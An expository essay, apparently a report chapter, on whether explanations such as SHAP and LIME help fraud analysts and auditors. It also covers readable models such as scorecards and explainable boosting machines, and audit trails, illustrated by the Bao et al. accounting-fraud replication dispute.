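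The analysts' results changed most when they had the score alone, with which they caught 25% of the frauds in 2021 and 49% in 2022. With SHAP explanations, they caught 31% and 38%. The explanations seemed to help in 2021 because they offset some of the harm done by the score, which did no such harm in 2022. It is unclear why the score did harm in 2021. The artificial fraud rate is a plausible reason, but the analysts had also had more practice by 2022.

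Three analysts at one merchant are a small basis for general conclusions. The order of the conditions was also fixed. In 2022, the analysts saw SHAP explanations first and fake ones last, by which time they may have learned to ignore explanations. Both experiments covered only payments the model could not classify with confidence, and neither tested counterfactuals, written summaries or readable models.

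The analysts also got no feedback on their decisions, though they regularly get it at work. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that explanations can teach people which facts matter. A short experiment without feedback would miss most of that benefit.

In interviews, one analyst said they ignored explanations that made no sense and worked faster as a result, while another double-checked them all. The analysts wanted explanations that were easy to verify against the payment data and a record of how accurate earlier explanations had been.

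### More confidence, but not more accuracy

In 2022 the analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME explanations. Regret was also highest with LIME, although the difference was not significant. Fake explanations did not raise the analysts' confidence, so they could evidently tell good explanations from bad ones, but this ability made no measurable difference to their decisions.

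A larger experiment found much the same. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 reviews from 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets, one of them on card fraud. The researchers compared showing reviewers no explanation with showing them one of eight versions of SHAP, and none of the eight reliably improved accuracy.

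Conditional SHAP raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%. Interventional SHAP, which is better suited to showing what caused a flag, raised them by only 11%, within the margin of error. Explanations that scored better on standard faithfulness tests were not clearer to the participants. Several of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, so they had little commercial reason to look for a negative result.

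More confidence is dangerous when the model is wrong. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, June 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 online participants judged whether cars were worth more than 15,000 dollars. They had help from a random forest that the researchers had manipulated to make some clear mistakes, and about half also saw SHAP explanations.

The explanations made the model seem more transparent, and participants who found it more transparent were less likely to replace a correct answer with the model's wrong one. But these participants also trusted the model more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were correlated with accepting more wrong advice. These correlations come from laypeople pricing cars, so they show how over-reliance might arise among fraud analysts but don't measure how common it is.

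More persuasive explanations do not seem to help people make more accurate decisions than an AI. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of the participants who saw only an AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among participants given neutral explanations and lower among those given persuasive ones.

### Auditors who discount machine advice

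Auditors can also trust a computer's advice too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give advice less weight when it comes from a computer than when the same advice comes from a person. In *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022), auditors received evidence that contradicted an estimate in a client's accounts. They proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. Misstatements could therefore remain in the accounts even if the firm's model is accurate.

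*Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) found that auditors given less specific explanations thought less about the evidence and made judgements typical of algorithm aversion. More specific explanations may therefore reduce some of these problems.

Distrust can have other causes, though. Researchers writing for the Illinois CPA Society (2026) had expected opacity to put experienced auditors off AI, but came to see the auditors' reluctance as a response to a threat to their professional identity. If the researchers are right, a SHAP chart will do little to persuade an auditor who feels that the software is taking over their job.

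None of these experiments tested whether explanations help auditors find fraud. Gonzalez and Amo have designed an experiment on financial fraud detection, but it measures trust, which can rise even if decisions don't improve.

### When an explanation adds something

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a reason for the mixed results. It measures how much an explanation could add to what people can already work out themselves. Explanations added useful information and decisions improved when people had to spot deceptive texts, but explanations added almost nothing and decisions improved little when people judged whether reviews were positive or negative.

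The merchant's analysts were probably closer to the second situation. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest the model detected the same signals in the payment data that the analysts would have noticed themselves.

Explanations are more useful when the reviewer has information that the model lacks. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested this with a loan that an AI had labelled high risk. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, participants could pay to learn whether a two-year employment gap was the reason for the label. They then found out that the applicant had spent those two years on a full-time professional course. Participants who knew that the gap was the reason for the label could now discount it.

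Explanations improved accuracy in this experiment, but participants had undervalued them beforehand. People's preferences can therefore be wrong in either direction.

The same could happen with the invented journal entry for 480,000 euros. Suppose the auditor has already seen the contract with a new customer and knows that the client opened the unused account for that customer in December. An explanation that names the unused account would let the auditor judge how much suspicion remains, but a ranking alone would not.

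### A rule that requires an explanation with every alert

The experiments do not support such a rule if its purpose is to improve reviewers' decisions. At 16 extra seconds per alert, SHAP explanations would also add more than four hours of staff time for every 1,000 alerts. Customers who dispute a blocked payment and validators who check a model may still need explanations, but the bank could produce those on request.

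The rule would also be easy to satisfy without achieving anything, since a bank could attach six irrelevant facts to each alert and have an explanation on file for every one. Some alerts may have no reliable explanation. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) could build the necessary checks for only some cases, and it recommends reporting which cases do and do not get an explanation.

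A regulator who wants better reviews could require banks to test whether explanations help their own staff. Reviewers would judge past cases with known outcomes, with and without explanations, and fraud would be as common in the test as it is in their real work. The test should include plenty of cases the model got wrong, because those are the cases where relying too much on the model leads to mistakes.

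A bank's trial would have to be larger than the experiments so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 49% to 38% in the share of frauds caught, the bank would need about 300 frauds in each condition. At a fraud rate of 15%, that means around 2,100 payments per condition, four times as many as in the 2022 experiment.

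## Models built to be readable

Developers can train a model whose calculation is readable enough to serve as its own explanation, instead of using SHAP or LIME to explain a model that people can't follow. The M-score is one such model. Newer readable models can also fit curves and combinations of inputs, and on some fraud data they rank cases about as well as boosted trees.

### Scorecards, rule lists and additive models

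A scorecard gives whole-number points for simple facts, and a table converts the total into a risk. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows one with five lines that predicts whether police will arrest a released prisoner again within three years. Two or more earlier arrests add a point, for instance, and being 40 or older takes one away. A total of 1 means a risk of 50%, and a total of 2 means 73%. A program called RiskSLIM produced the card. It tries whole-number points from −10 to 10 and looks for the card with the lowest value of

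average prediction error + λ × number of lines,

where the developer chooses λ, the penalty for each extra line.

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that a reader checks in order until one applies. The program CORELS searches for the list that minimizes the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty of λ for each rule. If λ is 0.01, it adds a rule only when the rule cuts errors by at least 1% of all cases. That setting would not work for company accounts, because only 0.7% of firm-years in the American dataset have a fraud label. An empty list that never flags fraud is wrong in only those cases, so no rule could cut errors by the required 1%. The developer would have to lower λ or give missed frauds much more weight than other errors.

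An additive model has a separate curve for each input. It reads one value off each curve and adds them up:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₁₂(*x*₁, *x*₂) + …

Here *p* is the probability of fraud, β₀ is a constant, and terms such as *f*₁₂ cover selected pairs of inputs. The best-known version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM). *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how it works. The program fits a small tree to one input, uses it to correct that input's curve slightly, and moves on to the next input, cycling through the inputs many times. Because each of these trees uses only one input, the hundreds of trees fitted to an input add up to a single curve. The trees in an ordinary boosted ensemble mix inputs, so they cannot be combined in this way. The program then adds terms for the most useful pairs of inputs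 and stores the curves and pair terms as lookup tables.

### The invented company in an additive model

The table below is a complete additive model with three inputs, made up for this example. The rows in bold apply to the invented company.

| Input | Range | Points |
|---|---|---|
| **Constant** | | **−5.0** |
| Receivables index | 1.0 or less | −0.3 |
| | Above 1.0, up to 1.2 | 0 |
| | **Above 1.2, up to 1.5** | **+0.9** |
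| | Above 1.5 | +0.3 |
| Sales index | 1.1 or less | −0.1 |
| | **Above 1.1, up to 1.4** | **+0.2** |
| | Above 1.4 | +0.6 |
| Accruals | 0.04 or less | −0.1 |
| | **Above 0.04** | **+0.7** |
| Receivables and accruals together | **Above 1.2 and above 0.04** | **+0.4** |
| | All other combinations | 0 |

The company's points add up to −2.8, which gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^2.8), or 5.7%. An audit firm that looks into every company above 4% would look into this one.

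Receivables contribute most. With a receivables index of 1.15, the company would lose the 0.9 points and the 0.4 for the combination, and its probability would fall to 1.6%. With accruals of 0.03, it would fall to 1.8%. Slower sales growth alone would not be enough, because even a sales index of 1.05 leaves the probability at 4.3%. A reviewer can work this out from the table without a separate explanation method.

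The table also contains a mistake. The points for receivables drop from 0.9 to 0.3 when the index passes 1.5, so the model would give the same company a probability of 3.2% at an index of 1.6 and not flag it. Customers who pay later should not make a company look safer. Perhaps the training data had only a few companies in that range, and most of them were honest. A developer who notices the drop can retrain the model so that the curve never falls.

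### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models. Her main reasons are that explanations added afterwards are not faithful to the model, that readable models are often just as accurate, and that their errors are easier to find.

Rudin argues that an explanation cannot be completely faithful to a black box, because it could then replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%. The explanation may also use different inputs from the model. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting reoffending, with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin thinks COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal record.

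This reasoning applies best to explanations that imitate the model with a second model, as LIME does, but it is too strong as a general claim. A counterfactual explanation, for example, covers very little but is exactly true of the model. A fairer complaint is that explanations leave things out. In Uddin's tests, ten reasons accounted for only about half of an alert's score from boosted trees, whereas five numbers account for the whole score in the additive model above.

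Rudin also points out that people often have information that the model doesn't include, and that a black box gives them no way to adjust the score for it. Suppose the auditor has confirmed that the company's receivables rose because of a real new supermarket customer. Removing the points for receivables and for the combination gives 1.6%. The correction is rough because the same unpaid bills also raise accruals, but the auditor can see exactly what it covers.

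### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs. In one example, a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted arrests in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs.

Fazel, Bakhtiary and Bigdeli (2026) report the most direct test on fraud in *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine*. They used a public dataset of 284,807 European card payments, 492 of them fraudulent, and tested each model on payments held back from training. The counts below are approximations calculated from their average recall and precision.

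| Model | AUC | Frauds caught (of 492) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.983 | 375 | 34 |
| Logistic regression | 0.979 | 397 | 122 |
| XGBoost | 0.977 | 404 | 97 |
| Random forest | 0.976 | 374 | 23 |
| Single decision tree | 0.924 | 399 | 172 |

The EBM has the highest AUC, but the comparison favours it because all the models used the 18 inputs that the EBM had ranked highest. The differences in frauds caught and false alarms probably come from the training settings and have little to do with readability. The best settings for logistic regression, XGBoost and the single tree counted each fraud ten times in training, which makes a model flag more cases, while the best settings for the EBM and the forest did not.

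Liyanage and Thayasivam cite another test on the same data, in which the EBM and XGBoost both scored 0.981, logistic regression 0.979 and the random forest only 0.950. The random forest's score differed more between the two tests than the EBM's and XGBoost's scores differed from each other in either test, so how developers set up a model can matter more than whether people can read it.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) provides a broader and more neutral comparison, using carefully tuned models on 51 datasets, several of which involve tasks close to fraud detection. The table shows AUCs.

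| Dataset | EBM | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy of Polish companies | 0.962 | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.957 | 0.979 |
| Credit card default | 0.783 | 0.745 | 0.780 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Home equity loans | 0.799 | 0.786 | 0.792 | 0.797 | 0.801 |
| Use of shopping coupons | 0.807 | 0.735 | 0.817 | 0.842 | 0.851 |

On the three financial datasets, the EBM beats the random forest and is within 0.005 of XGBoost. The best model for bankruptcy is TabPFNv2, a pretrained neural network for small tables. It ranks 2.1% of company pairs in the wrong order, compared with 3.8% for the EBM. The EBM also does clearly worse on coupons. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many inputs.

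Across all 51 datasets, the ratings imply that XGBoost beats the EBM about 73% of the time and the EBM beats the random forest about 62% of the time. However, Erickson and colleagues left out data that change over time, and fraudsters change their methods.

Short rule lists lose much more detection performance. *RIFF* (Martins, Bravo and colleagues, 2024) evaluated them on a dataset of 3.5 million real transactions, about 7% of them fraudulent, using the later transactions for the test. Each method could wrongly flag up to 1% of the honest transactions. LightGBM caught 53% of the frauds, lists with an average of three or four rules caught 38%, and thirteen rules that experts had tuned by hand caught 16%. The rule lists were learned from a small sample of the training data, which may have lowered their result.

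Readable additive models lose little accuracy on ordinary tables of financial data, but models limited to a handful of rules lose more. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification, so nobody can say in advance which will do best.

### Networks, payment histories and text

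An additive model needs its inputs in columns, but some evidence of fraud does not come that way. For example, a new employee's salary might go to an account held by the emergency contact of the manager who hired them. No single record looks odd, and the link appears only when someone connects the records.

In *Payroll Fraud Detection in Synthetic HR/ERP Graphs*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested models on such cases in artificial payroll systems where 2% of new employees and vendors were suspicious. Rules that checked direct matches and control records had an average precision of 0.50, and a graph network had 0.71. Boosted trees did best, at 0.80, after the researchers used database queries to follow the chains of records and stored the results as columns.

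Those columns are readable even though boosted trees are not, and an additive model could use them too. The study did not test one, so it is unknown how much worse, if at all, a readable model would perform here. The graph network did slightly better when 40% of the links between records failed, so it may suit messy data better. The researchers also tuned the boosted trees but not the graph networks.

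*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) takes a similar approach to payments. One of its 79 inputs, the number of different people who have sent money to an account, ranked ninth in importance.

Payment histories can also become columns, such as the number of purchases in the past hour. These columns lose the order of events unless a developer adds one for a particular pattern, such as a tiny test purchase followed by a large one. A network that processes the whole sequence could find patterns nobody thought of, but in Uddin's tests, an LSTM given each card's recent history still did worse than boosted trees.

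Raw text is harder to put into columns without losing meaning. The text networks and language models described earlier sometimes beat simpler models, but this may be partly because they recognise the companies, so the size of their real advantage is uncertain.

### Whether errors are easier to find

Rudin helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the results to find and correct problems in the data.

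A readable model makes errors like the drop in the receivables curve easier to see. Post hoc explanations can expose errors too, as LIME did with the messages about religion. Rudin accepts that explaining a black box would also have revealed one well-known error, in which a medical network relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images.

A readable model also helps only if people can understand its inputs. To protect privacy, the card dataset replaces nearly all the original facts with 28 anonymous mixtures of them. Fazel and colleagues show a payment that the EBM flagged mainly because an input called V14 had a value of −3.46. An investigator could see the whole calculation but could not tell from it whether the reason was sensible.

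Some errors are easier to find with a test. Chen, Zhu and colleagues checked their artificial data with a model that was given only the shape of the network and none of the records that distinguish fraud from innocent links. It should have done no better than chance, but its AUC was 0.99. The shape alone revealed which cases were fraud, so the researchers rebuilt the data to match every fraud with an innocent case of the same shape.

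### Rules extracted from a forest

Some researchers try to get the accuracy of a forest and the clarity of rules together. An and Suh (2020), in *Identifying financial statement fraud with decision rules obtained from Modified Random Forest*, do this in four steps:

1. They make several smaller datasets to deal with the shortage of fraud cases, and grow a set of trees on each.
2. They remove every tree that is less accurate than the average of its set.
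3. They keep the set that performs best.
4. For each new company, they extract rules from that set to explain the result.

They report that the method outperformed the models they compared it with, and that inputs related to profit were among the most important.

The number of extracted rules one keeps determines whether they describe the forest or replace it. In the three-tree forest from earlier, the invented company met the conditions on one path in each tree. When these paths are combined, any company with a receivables index above 1.3, a sales index above 1.2 and accruals between 0.04 and 0.08 scores 0.6. This rule describes the forest exactly, but with 500 trees the same description could contain thousands of conditions.

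Keeping only the strongest path gives a much shorter rule, which flags any company with a receivables index above 1.2 and accruals above 0.04. But this rule is a different model from the forest. It would flag a company with a receivables index of 1.25, accruals of 0.05 and a sales index of 1.05, while the forest would score that company only 0.40 and not flag it.

In An and Suh's method, the remaining trees form a smaller forest that replaces the original and makes the decisions. The rules explain this smaller forest, so an auditor who receives a few rules should ask how often companies that meet them are flagged.

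Martins and colleagues go further and use the rules themselves to make decisions. Their program turns every branch of a tree into a rule, then repeatedly picks the most precise rule for the transactions not yet covered, until it reaches the limit on false alarms. On the real transactions, this raised the share of frauds caught from 32% to 36% for a single tree, but lowered it from 39% to 31% for a small sum of trees. Rules used this way need their own accuracy test, because the original model's results no longer apply.

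### Whether fraudsters can learn the rules

A common objection to readable models is that criminals can study them to learn how to avoid detection. Rudin replies that a system people can game is probably badly designed. Someone who raises their credit score, for example, should have become more creditworthy.

That answer does not work for payments. A thief who learns that the bank flags purchases made on two continents within an hour can wait two hours and still commit the fraud. It works somewhat better for company accounts. A manager who wants to keep receivables low after booking a false sale has to record a payment that never happened, and an auditor can check with the bank whether the cash arrived.

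A bank can keep a readable model private by showing its curves only to validators and supervisors. Criminals can still probe any model with small test payments, and a model with three rules is easier to work out than one with 500 trees. But Martins and colleagues note that fraud experts regularly change their rules to keep up with new schemes, which is easier when the rules are readable.

### Whether hundreds of curves are readable

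A model with 28 inputs has 28 curves and 378 possible pairs of inputs. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle only about seven items at once. Rule collections can be just as confusing. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) describes overlapping rules that push the same prediction in opposite directions, so no single rule shows the model's final prediction.

Using fewer inputs makes a model easier to read but less accurate. When Fazel and colleagues cut their EBM from 18 inputs to three, its AUC fell only from 0.983 to 0.975, but it caught about 28 fewer frauds and raised about 50 more false alarms.

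The problem is smaller for someone reviewing a single alert, who can look at the five largest terms and the sum of the rest. If that sum is very small, the five terms explain the alert almost completely. Otherwise, the reviewer knows how much they leave out.

A validator has to read every curve, but only once for each version of the model. The model just adds the curves and pairs together, so it has no other interactions to check. When inputs overlap, the validator has to read their curves together. For example, if a model includes both the receivables index and the number of days customers take to pay, one curve may rise while the other falls, and each will look wrong on its own. Some text models use millions of word counts, which is too many for anyone to check this way.

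### When a black box is still justified

In *Using Interpretable Machine Learning for Accounting Fraud Detection*, Lösse and Weißenberger (2023) consider an opaque model reasonable in only a few situations. One is when an authority chooses which companies to include in its routine checks, because it needs only a rough idea of risk. Auditors, by contrast, need a starting point for their enquiries, and false alarms create a great deal of work for them.

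Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder proposal would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are at the same task. For the transactions that Martins and colleagues studied, the report would show that LightGBM catches about 37 frauds in every 1,000 transactions and a short rule list about 27, with the same number of false alarms. It should also include an additive model, which they did not test and which might have closed much of the gap.

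## Traceability and the case for requiring it

Whichever model an organisation uses, it also has to decide which records to keep after the model has run. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct which artifacts (such as models and datasets), configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. An audit trail is the time-ordered set of records that makes this possible. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) noted that such trails were well established in safety-critical industries but not yet mature in AI.

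Some definitions are broader. The definition in *Outlining Traceability* (2021) also requires records of how a system was created and for what purpose, so that a reader can understand why it behaves as it does.

### Two test cases

A flag can be traceable even if the model that produced it is not interpretable. Suppose an audit firm scores companies with a forest of 500 decision trees and saves the forest, each company's figures, the threshold and a log of what the auditors did. Six years later, a court's expert loads the forest, enters one flagged company's figures and gets the original score of 0.60. The log shows that the threshold was 0.5 and that an auditor cleared the flag after eleven minutes without opening the sales contracts. The expert still cannot explain why the trees gave that score.

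A second firm uses the M-score, and its file contains one line: "M-score −1.64, above cut-off, extra work on receivables." A reviewer recalculates the score from the published accounts and gets −1.84, which is below the cut-off of −1.78. The firm may have used draft accounts that left out 10 million euros of customer payments received just before the year-end. Those accounts would show receivables of 100 million instead of 90 million and 10 million less cash flow, which gives a score of exactly −1.64. But a typing error could also have produced that figure. The file does not show which accounts the firm used, so nobody can reconstruct the flag, even though the formula is public.

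The first firm can partly make up for what it lacks by having its expert change the receivables index to 1.30, rerun the saved forest and check whether the flag disappears. The second firm cannot recover its inputs by rereading the formula.

Traceability also differs from reproducibility, which means that repeating a calculation gives the same result, whether or not that result is correct. The expert reproduced the score of 0.60, but rerunning the calculation cannot reproduce the auditor's eleven minutes.

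Even a complete log creates accountability only if someone outside the organisation may ask for it. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses a model by Bovens in which an actor owes an account to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a professional body, that can question the actor and impose consequences.

### Seventeen split fraud cases

A dispute over the boosted ensemble for American company accounts, described earlier, shows how important the records behind a model are. Bao, Ke and colleagues (2020) reported in *Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms* that the ensemble beat two older models "by a large margin". One was a logistic regression based on the work of Dechow and colleagues. For 2003 to 2008, the regression found 9 fraudulent firm-years among the top 1% of scores, and the ensemble found 16. Bao, Ke and colleagues posted their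 program and data online.

Frauds that last several years complicate such a test, because the model may simply recognise the company, as some text models did. The researchers trained each model on data that ended two years before the test year, but a long fraud could still appear in both periods. The paper described a safeguard, which was to relabel such a fraud's training years as honest.

To apply the safeguard, the program listed the case numbers of all frauds in the test year and changed the label of every training row with a matching number. Walker, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, noticed that each number was the SEC's own case number with an extra digit at the end. For 396 of the 413 cases the digit was always 1, but for the other 17 it changed from 1 to 2 partway through the fraud. The program treated each of these 17 cases as two separate frauds, so the safeguard could miss them.

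One of the 17 was Delphi Corporation, whose SEC case, number 2504, covers 2000 to 2004. The dataset has no row for 2002 because a figure for debt issuance was missing. Delphi's rows are numbered 25041 before the gap and 25042 after it. For the 2003 test, the program searched the training data for 25042, found no match, and left Delphi's earlier reports labelled as fraud. The model then flagged Delphi in 2003 and 2004, and both flags counted as hits. The SEC did not publish the case until 2006, so a real forecaster could not have had that label in 2003.

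The posted dataset also contained the original case numbers. Walker put them back, changed nothing else and ran the program again.

| Correct hits | Published | Rerun with the posted files | Rerun with original case numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 and 2004 | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| 2005 to 2008 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| **Total** | **16** | **15** | **9** |
| **Precision** | **4.5%** | **4.2%** | **2.5%** |

The 17 cases made up 4% of all fraud cases but accounted for 10 of the 16 published hits. With the original numbers, the new model's precision was slightly below the 2.63% the paper had reported for the older regression. Walker could not explain why the posted files gave 15 hits instead of 16.

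### The reply, the erratum and the journal's inquiry

Walker had asked the researchers about the numbering before publishing the critique. Bin Ke replied for the group that they treated a fraud as serial only if its years were consecutive in their sample. The paper did not mention this condition. The sample had gaps because the researchers dropped any row missing any of the 28 amounts, although they had filled in zeros for four of those amounts.

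*A Response to "Critique of an Article on Machine Learning"* (Bao, Ke and colleagues, 2021) found no evidence that either the missing values or the treatment of serial fraud altered their conclusions. Walker (2021) describes their arguments in *Rejoinder to the Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*. They said that Walker should have readjusted the number of trees after changing the labels, and that doing so gave 10 hits. They also pointed to other test periods and argued that case numbers alone might be the wrong way to identify a serial fraud, since some frauds come to light during the training period.

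That last argument would matter if the model's users had known about the frauds by then. But Gow (2022), in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?*, points out that a missing figure in a database is not evidence that a fraud had come to light. The model's labels also depended on SEC releases, which came later.

Walker replied that 10 hits were much closer to 9 than to 16. The older regression now scored higher, at 0.0273 against 0.0237, on the ranking measure the researchers had preferred, which gives more credit for frauds near the top of the list.

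The *Journal of Accounting Research* published an erratum to the original paper in 2022. According to Gow, the corrected count was 10 hits against 8 for the older regression. A difference of two hits in six years could easily be chance. The new model's AUC was still 7.7% higher, but its score on the preferred ranking measure was 13.2% lower. The model may be better at ranking companies overall, but the evidence no longer shows a clear advantage at the top of the list, where investigators would look.

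The erratum attributed the problem to "an error in the program codes" (quoted in Klein (2023), *Journal of Accounting Research's Report on Its Own Research-Misconduct Investigation*). Walker (2022), in *Erroneous Erratum to Accounting Fraud Article*, objected that the error was in the dataset, not the program, and that the researchers had never explained how it got there. Gow agrees that nothing in the posted program caused it, and reports that Walker counted 8 hits for each model. Gow adds that the researchers defended the numbering in 2021 as if it were a design choice, and called it an error only in 2022.

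Walker asked the journal to investigate possible research misconduct. In June 2023 the journal sent Walker an unpublished report. Two reviewers had concluded that the evidence did not definitively establish misconduct, and the senior editors closed the case. Klein, who edits the journal that published Walker's articles, does not accuse the researchers of misconduct but complains that the report never examined how the case numbers came to be split.

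### What the posted files could settle

Walker and Gow could check so much because the researchers had posted more than a description of their method.

| Posted file | What it let others find out |
|---|---|
| Final dataset with both sets of case numbers | Which 17 cases had two numbers, and how the results changed without them |
| Program for training and testing | How the case numbers affected the labels |
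| The model's predictions | Which of the 16 hits belonged to the 17 cases |
| Program for preparing the data | Which missing amounts the researchers had replaced with zero |

Gow thinks the journal's data policy was critical. If the researchers had posted only a list of fraudulent companies, nobody could have found the split numbers.

The code that assigned the new numbers was not among the files. Gow wrote about 14 lines of code that reproduce the numbering for 16 of the 17 cases, and finds it difficult to see how anyone could have done this inadvertently. But this code is a reconstruction and cannot show who made the decision or what they intended.

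It did uncover another problem. The company in the 17th case was the subject of two SEC cases that overlapped in 2000 and 2001. The data preparation program kept only one row per company and year, so it deleted one of the two cases more or less at random.

The files also did not show how the researchers had chosen 3,000 trees for their model. Using data reserved for such choices, Walker later found that 1,000 trees worked best, and Gow found that 900 did. Without a record of the original choice, readers cannot tell whether the researchers made it before they saw the test results. The final dataset also includes fraud cases missing from the posted list.

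SHAP would probably not have revealed the split numbers. It could have correctly shown how much sales, debt and other amounts contributed to Delphi's score, but not that the model had trained on Delphi's earlier reports as examples of fraud.

### The argument for an audit trail

The case for requiring an audit trail rests on four premises:

1. Fraud flags have consequences for people and companies.
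2. Those who act on flags must be able to justify their decisions to others.
3. To justify a decision, they need the inputs, the model version, the threshold and the human steps.
4. Nobody can recover these later unless somebody recorded them at the time.

If all four are true, organisations that act on fraud flags should have to keep these records. The argument applies even to readable models, because the second audit firm's M-score was readable and still impossible to justify.

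### Flags that lead to nothing

The first premise is hard to deny when a bank blocks a card or an auditor challenges a company's revenue. But most flags are false alarms that an analyst clears within a minute or two, and keeping a detailed record of each may seem wasteful.

An audit trail has to include decisions not to act as well as blocked payments. A customer who loses 20,000 euros in a fraudulent transfer will want to know whether the bank's model flagged it and, if so, why somebody cleared the flag. If the transfer scored just below the threshold, the customer may still ask why it went through.

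### Whether good results are enough

A bank might accept that it must answer for its results but deny that it must justify each decision. A supervisor could check only how many frauds the bank catches and how many honest customers it blocks. This would be cheaper, and the bank could change its methods freely as long as the results stayed good.

Results are hard to measure in fraud detection, though, because so many frauds never get a label. Checking the measurements also requires records. The 16 hits came from an outcome test, and Walker could find the problem only by examining the data behind it.

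Average results also don't resolve an individual complaint. If a bank blocks a customer's card because it confused them with someone of the same name, telling them that the model is usually right doesn't help them.

Cobbe and colleagues take their alternative from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. Courts reviewing these decisions generally ask whether the decision-maker considered all the relevant information, ignored irrelevant information and avoided even the appearance of bias, rather than whether the decision was right. Public bodies have no general duty to give reasons. Cobbe and colleagues propose reviewing automated decisions in a similar way, using records from a system's commissioning through to any later investigation.

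They do not argue that the legal standards for public bodies should apply to private companies. An online shop that refuses an order may owe the customer no justification. The second premise is therefore true only where a law, a contract or a professional rule creates a duty to justify the decision. Auditors and banks have many such duties, but the argument does not cover everyone who uses a fraud model.

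### Whether a record shows why

Reviewers can answer many important questions without understanding the model's calculation, which weakens the common objection to the third premise that a log records what happened but not why. Reviewers can check whether the bank used the right customer's data, whether the inputs were relevant and whether the analyst followed the procedure. Cobbe and colleagues argue that problems often begin outside the model, for example in an organisation's purpose for using it or in mistaken assumptions about its design. If the bank has saved the model and the inputs, an expert can also work out an explanation later.

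The objection is stronger when it concerns people's reasons. In the dispute over the 17 cases, outsiders established almost exactly what had happened to the data, but not why. A rerun cannot recover a person's reasons. The third premise therefore also needs to include a record of how the developers prepared the training data and labels, and short notes of the reasons for important choices. People can write self-serving notes, but a note dated before the results are known is better evidence than an explanation written after a complaint.

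The records also have to be connected. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, distinguishes traceability, which is how things are related, from justifiability, which is whether the evidence available at the time supported a decision. In one example, an automated system approved the release of an AI product based on test results, but the field that should have identified the tested version was empty in all fourteen evidence records. The system's own checks did not detect the problem. A bank could similarly have a validation report and a log of live decisions, but nothing to show that both refer to the same model.

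Some of the records needed to trace a decision may be held outside the bank. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes work by Singh, Cobbe and Norval on "decision provenance", which follows data across technical and organisational boundaries. If a payment's score depends on a vendor's rating of the customer's phone, the bank's log may contain the rating but not how the vendor arrived at it. To reconstruct the whole decision, the bank would need contractual access to the vendor's records.

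### What people can recover later

The fourth premise is too absolute. The M-score's weights are public, listed companies' annual reports remain available, and Gow reconstructed most of the case numbering without the original code, though only because the researchers had kept and published both sets of numbers.

A fraud model's decision about a payment is hard to reconstruct if the bank did not save the model's inputs. One input might be the customer's average spending over the past 30 days, which changes with every purchase. To recalculate that average for a payment made three years ago, the bank would need the full payment history, the exact formula used at the time and a way to exclude payments that reached its database only after the decision. It would also need the version of the model that was running that day. Even then, the result may be open to dispute, whereas a saved input value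 would not be.

Standard software doesn't necessarily save what is needed. Azarang examined the documentation of 47 platforms for delivering software and running AI models. By default, none recorded an identifier computed from the contents of the whole configuration, including the model version, instructions, tools and settings. Of the 27 platforms for running models and AI agents, 16 assigned version numbers by default, but such labels can be wrong. In one system Azarang describes, the release name was incorrect for twelve releases in a row.

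Azarang accepts that ordinary software records are sufficient when the model and its settings cannot change independently of the code. This may be true of a simple fraud model that does not change between releases. For other models, somebody has to decide in advance to keep additional records. Cobbe and colleagues think developers and managers often fail to do so because it does not occur to them that anyone will need the information. This is a reason to require an audit trail rather than leave the decision to each organisation.

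### The cost of keeping records

Storage is probably the smallest cost. At one kilobyte per payment, the scores and main inputs for all 111 billion European card payments in 2024 would take up 111 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. Staff time is more expensive. If analysts spend 30 seconds writing a reason for each decision, 1,000 alerts take more than eight extra hours.

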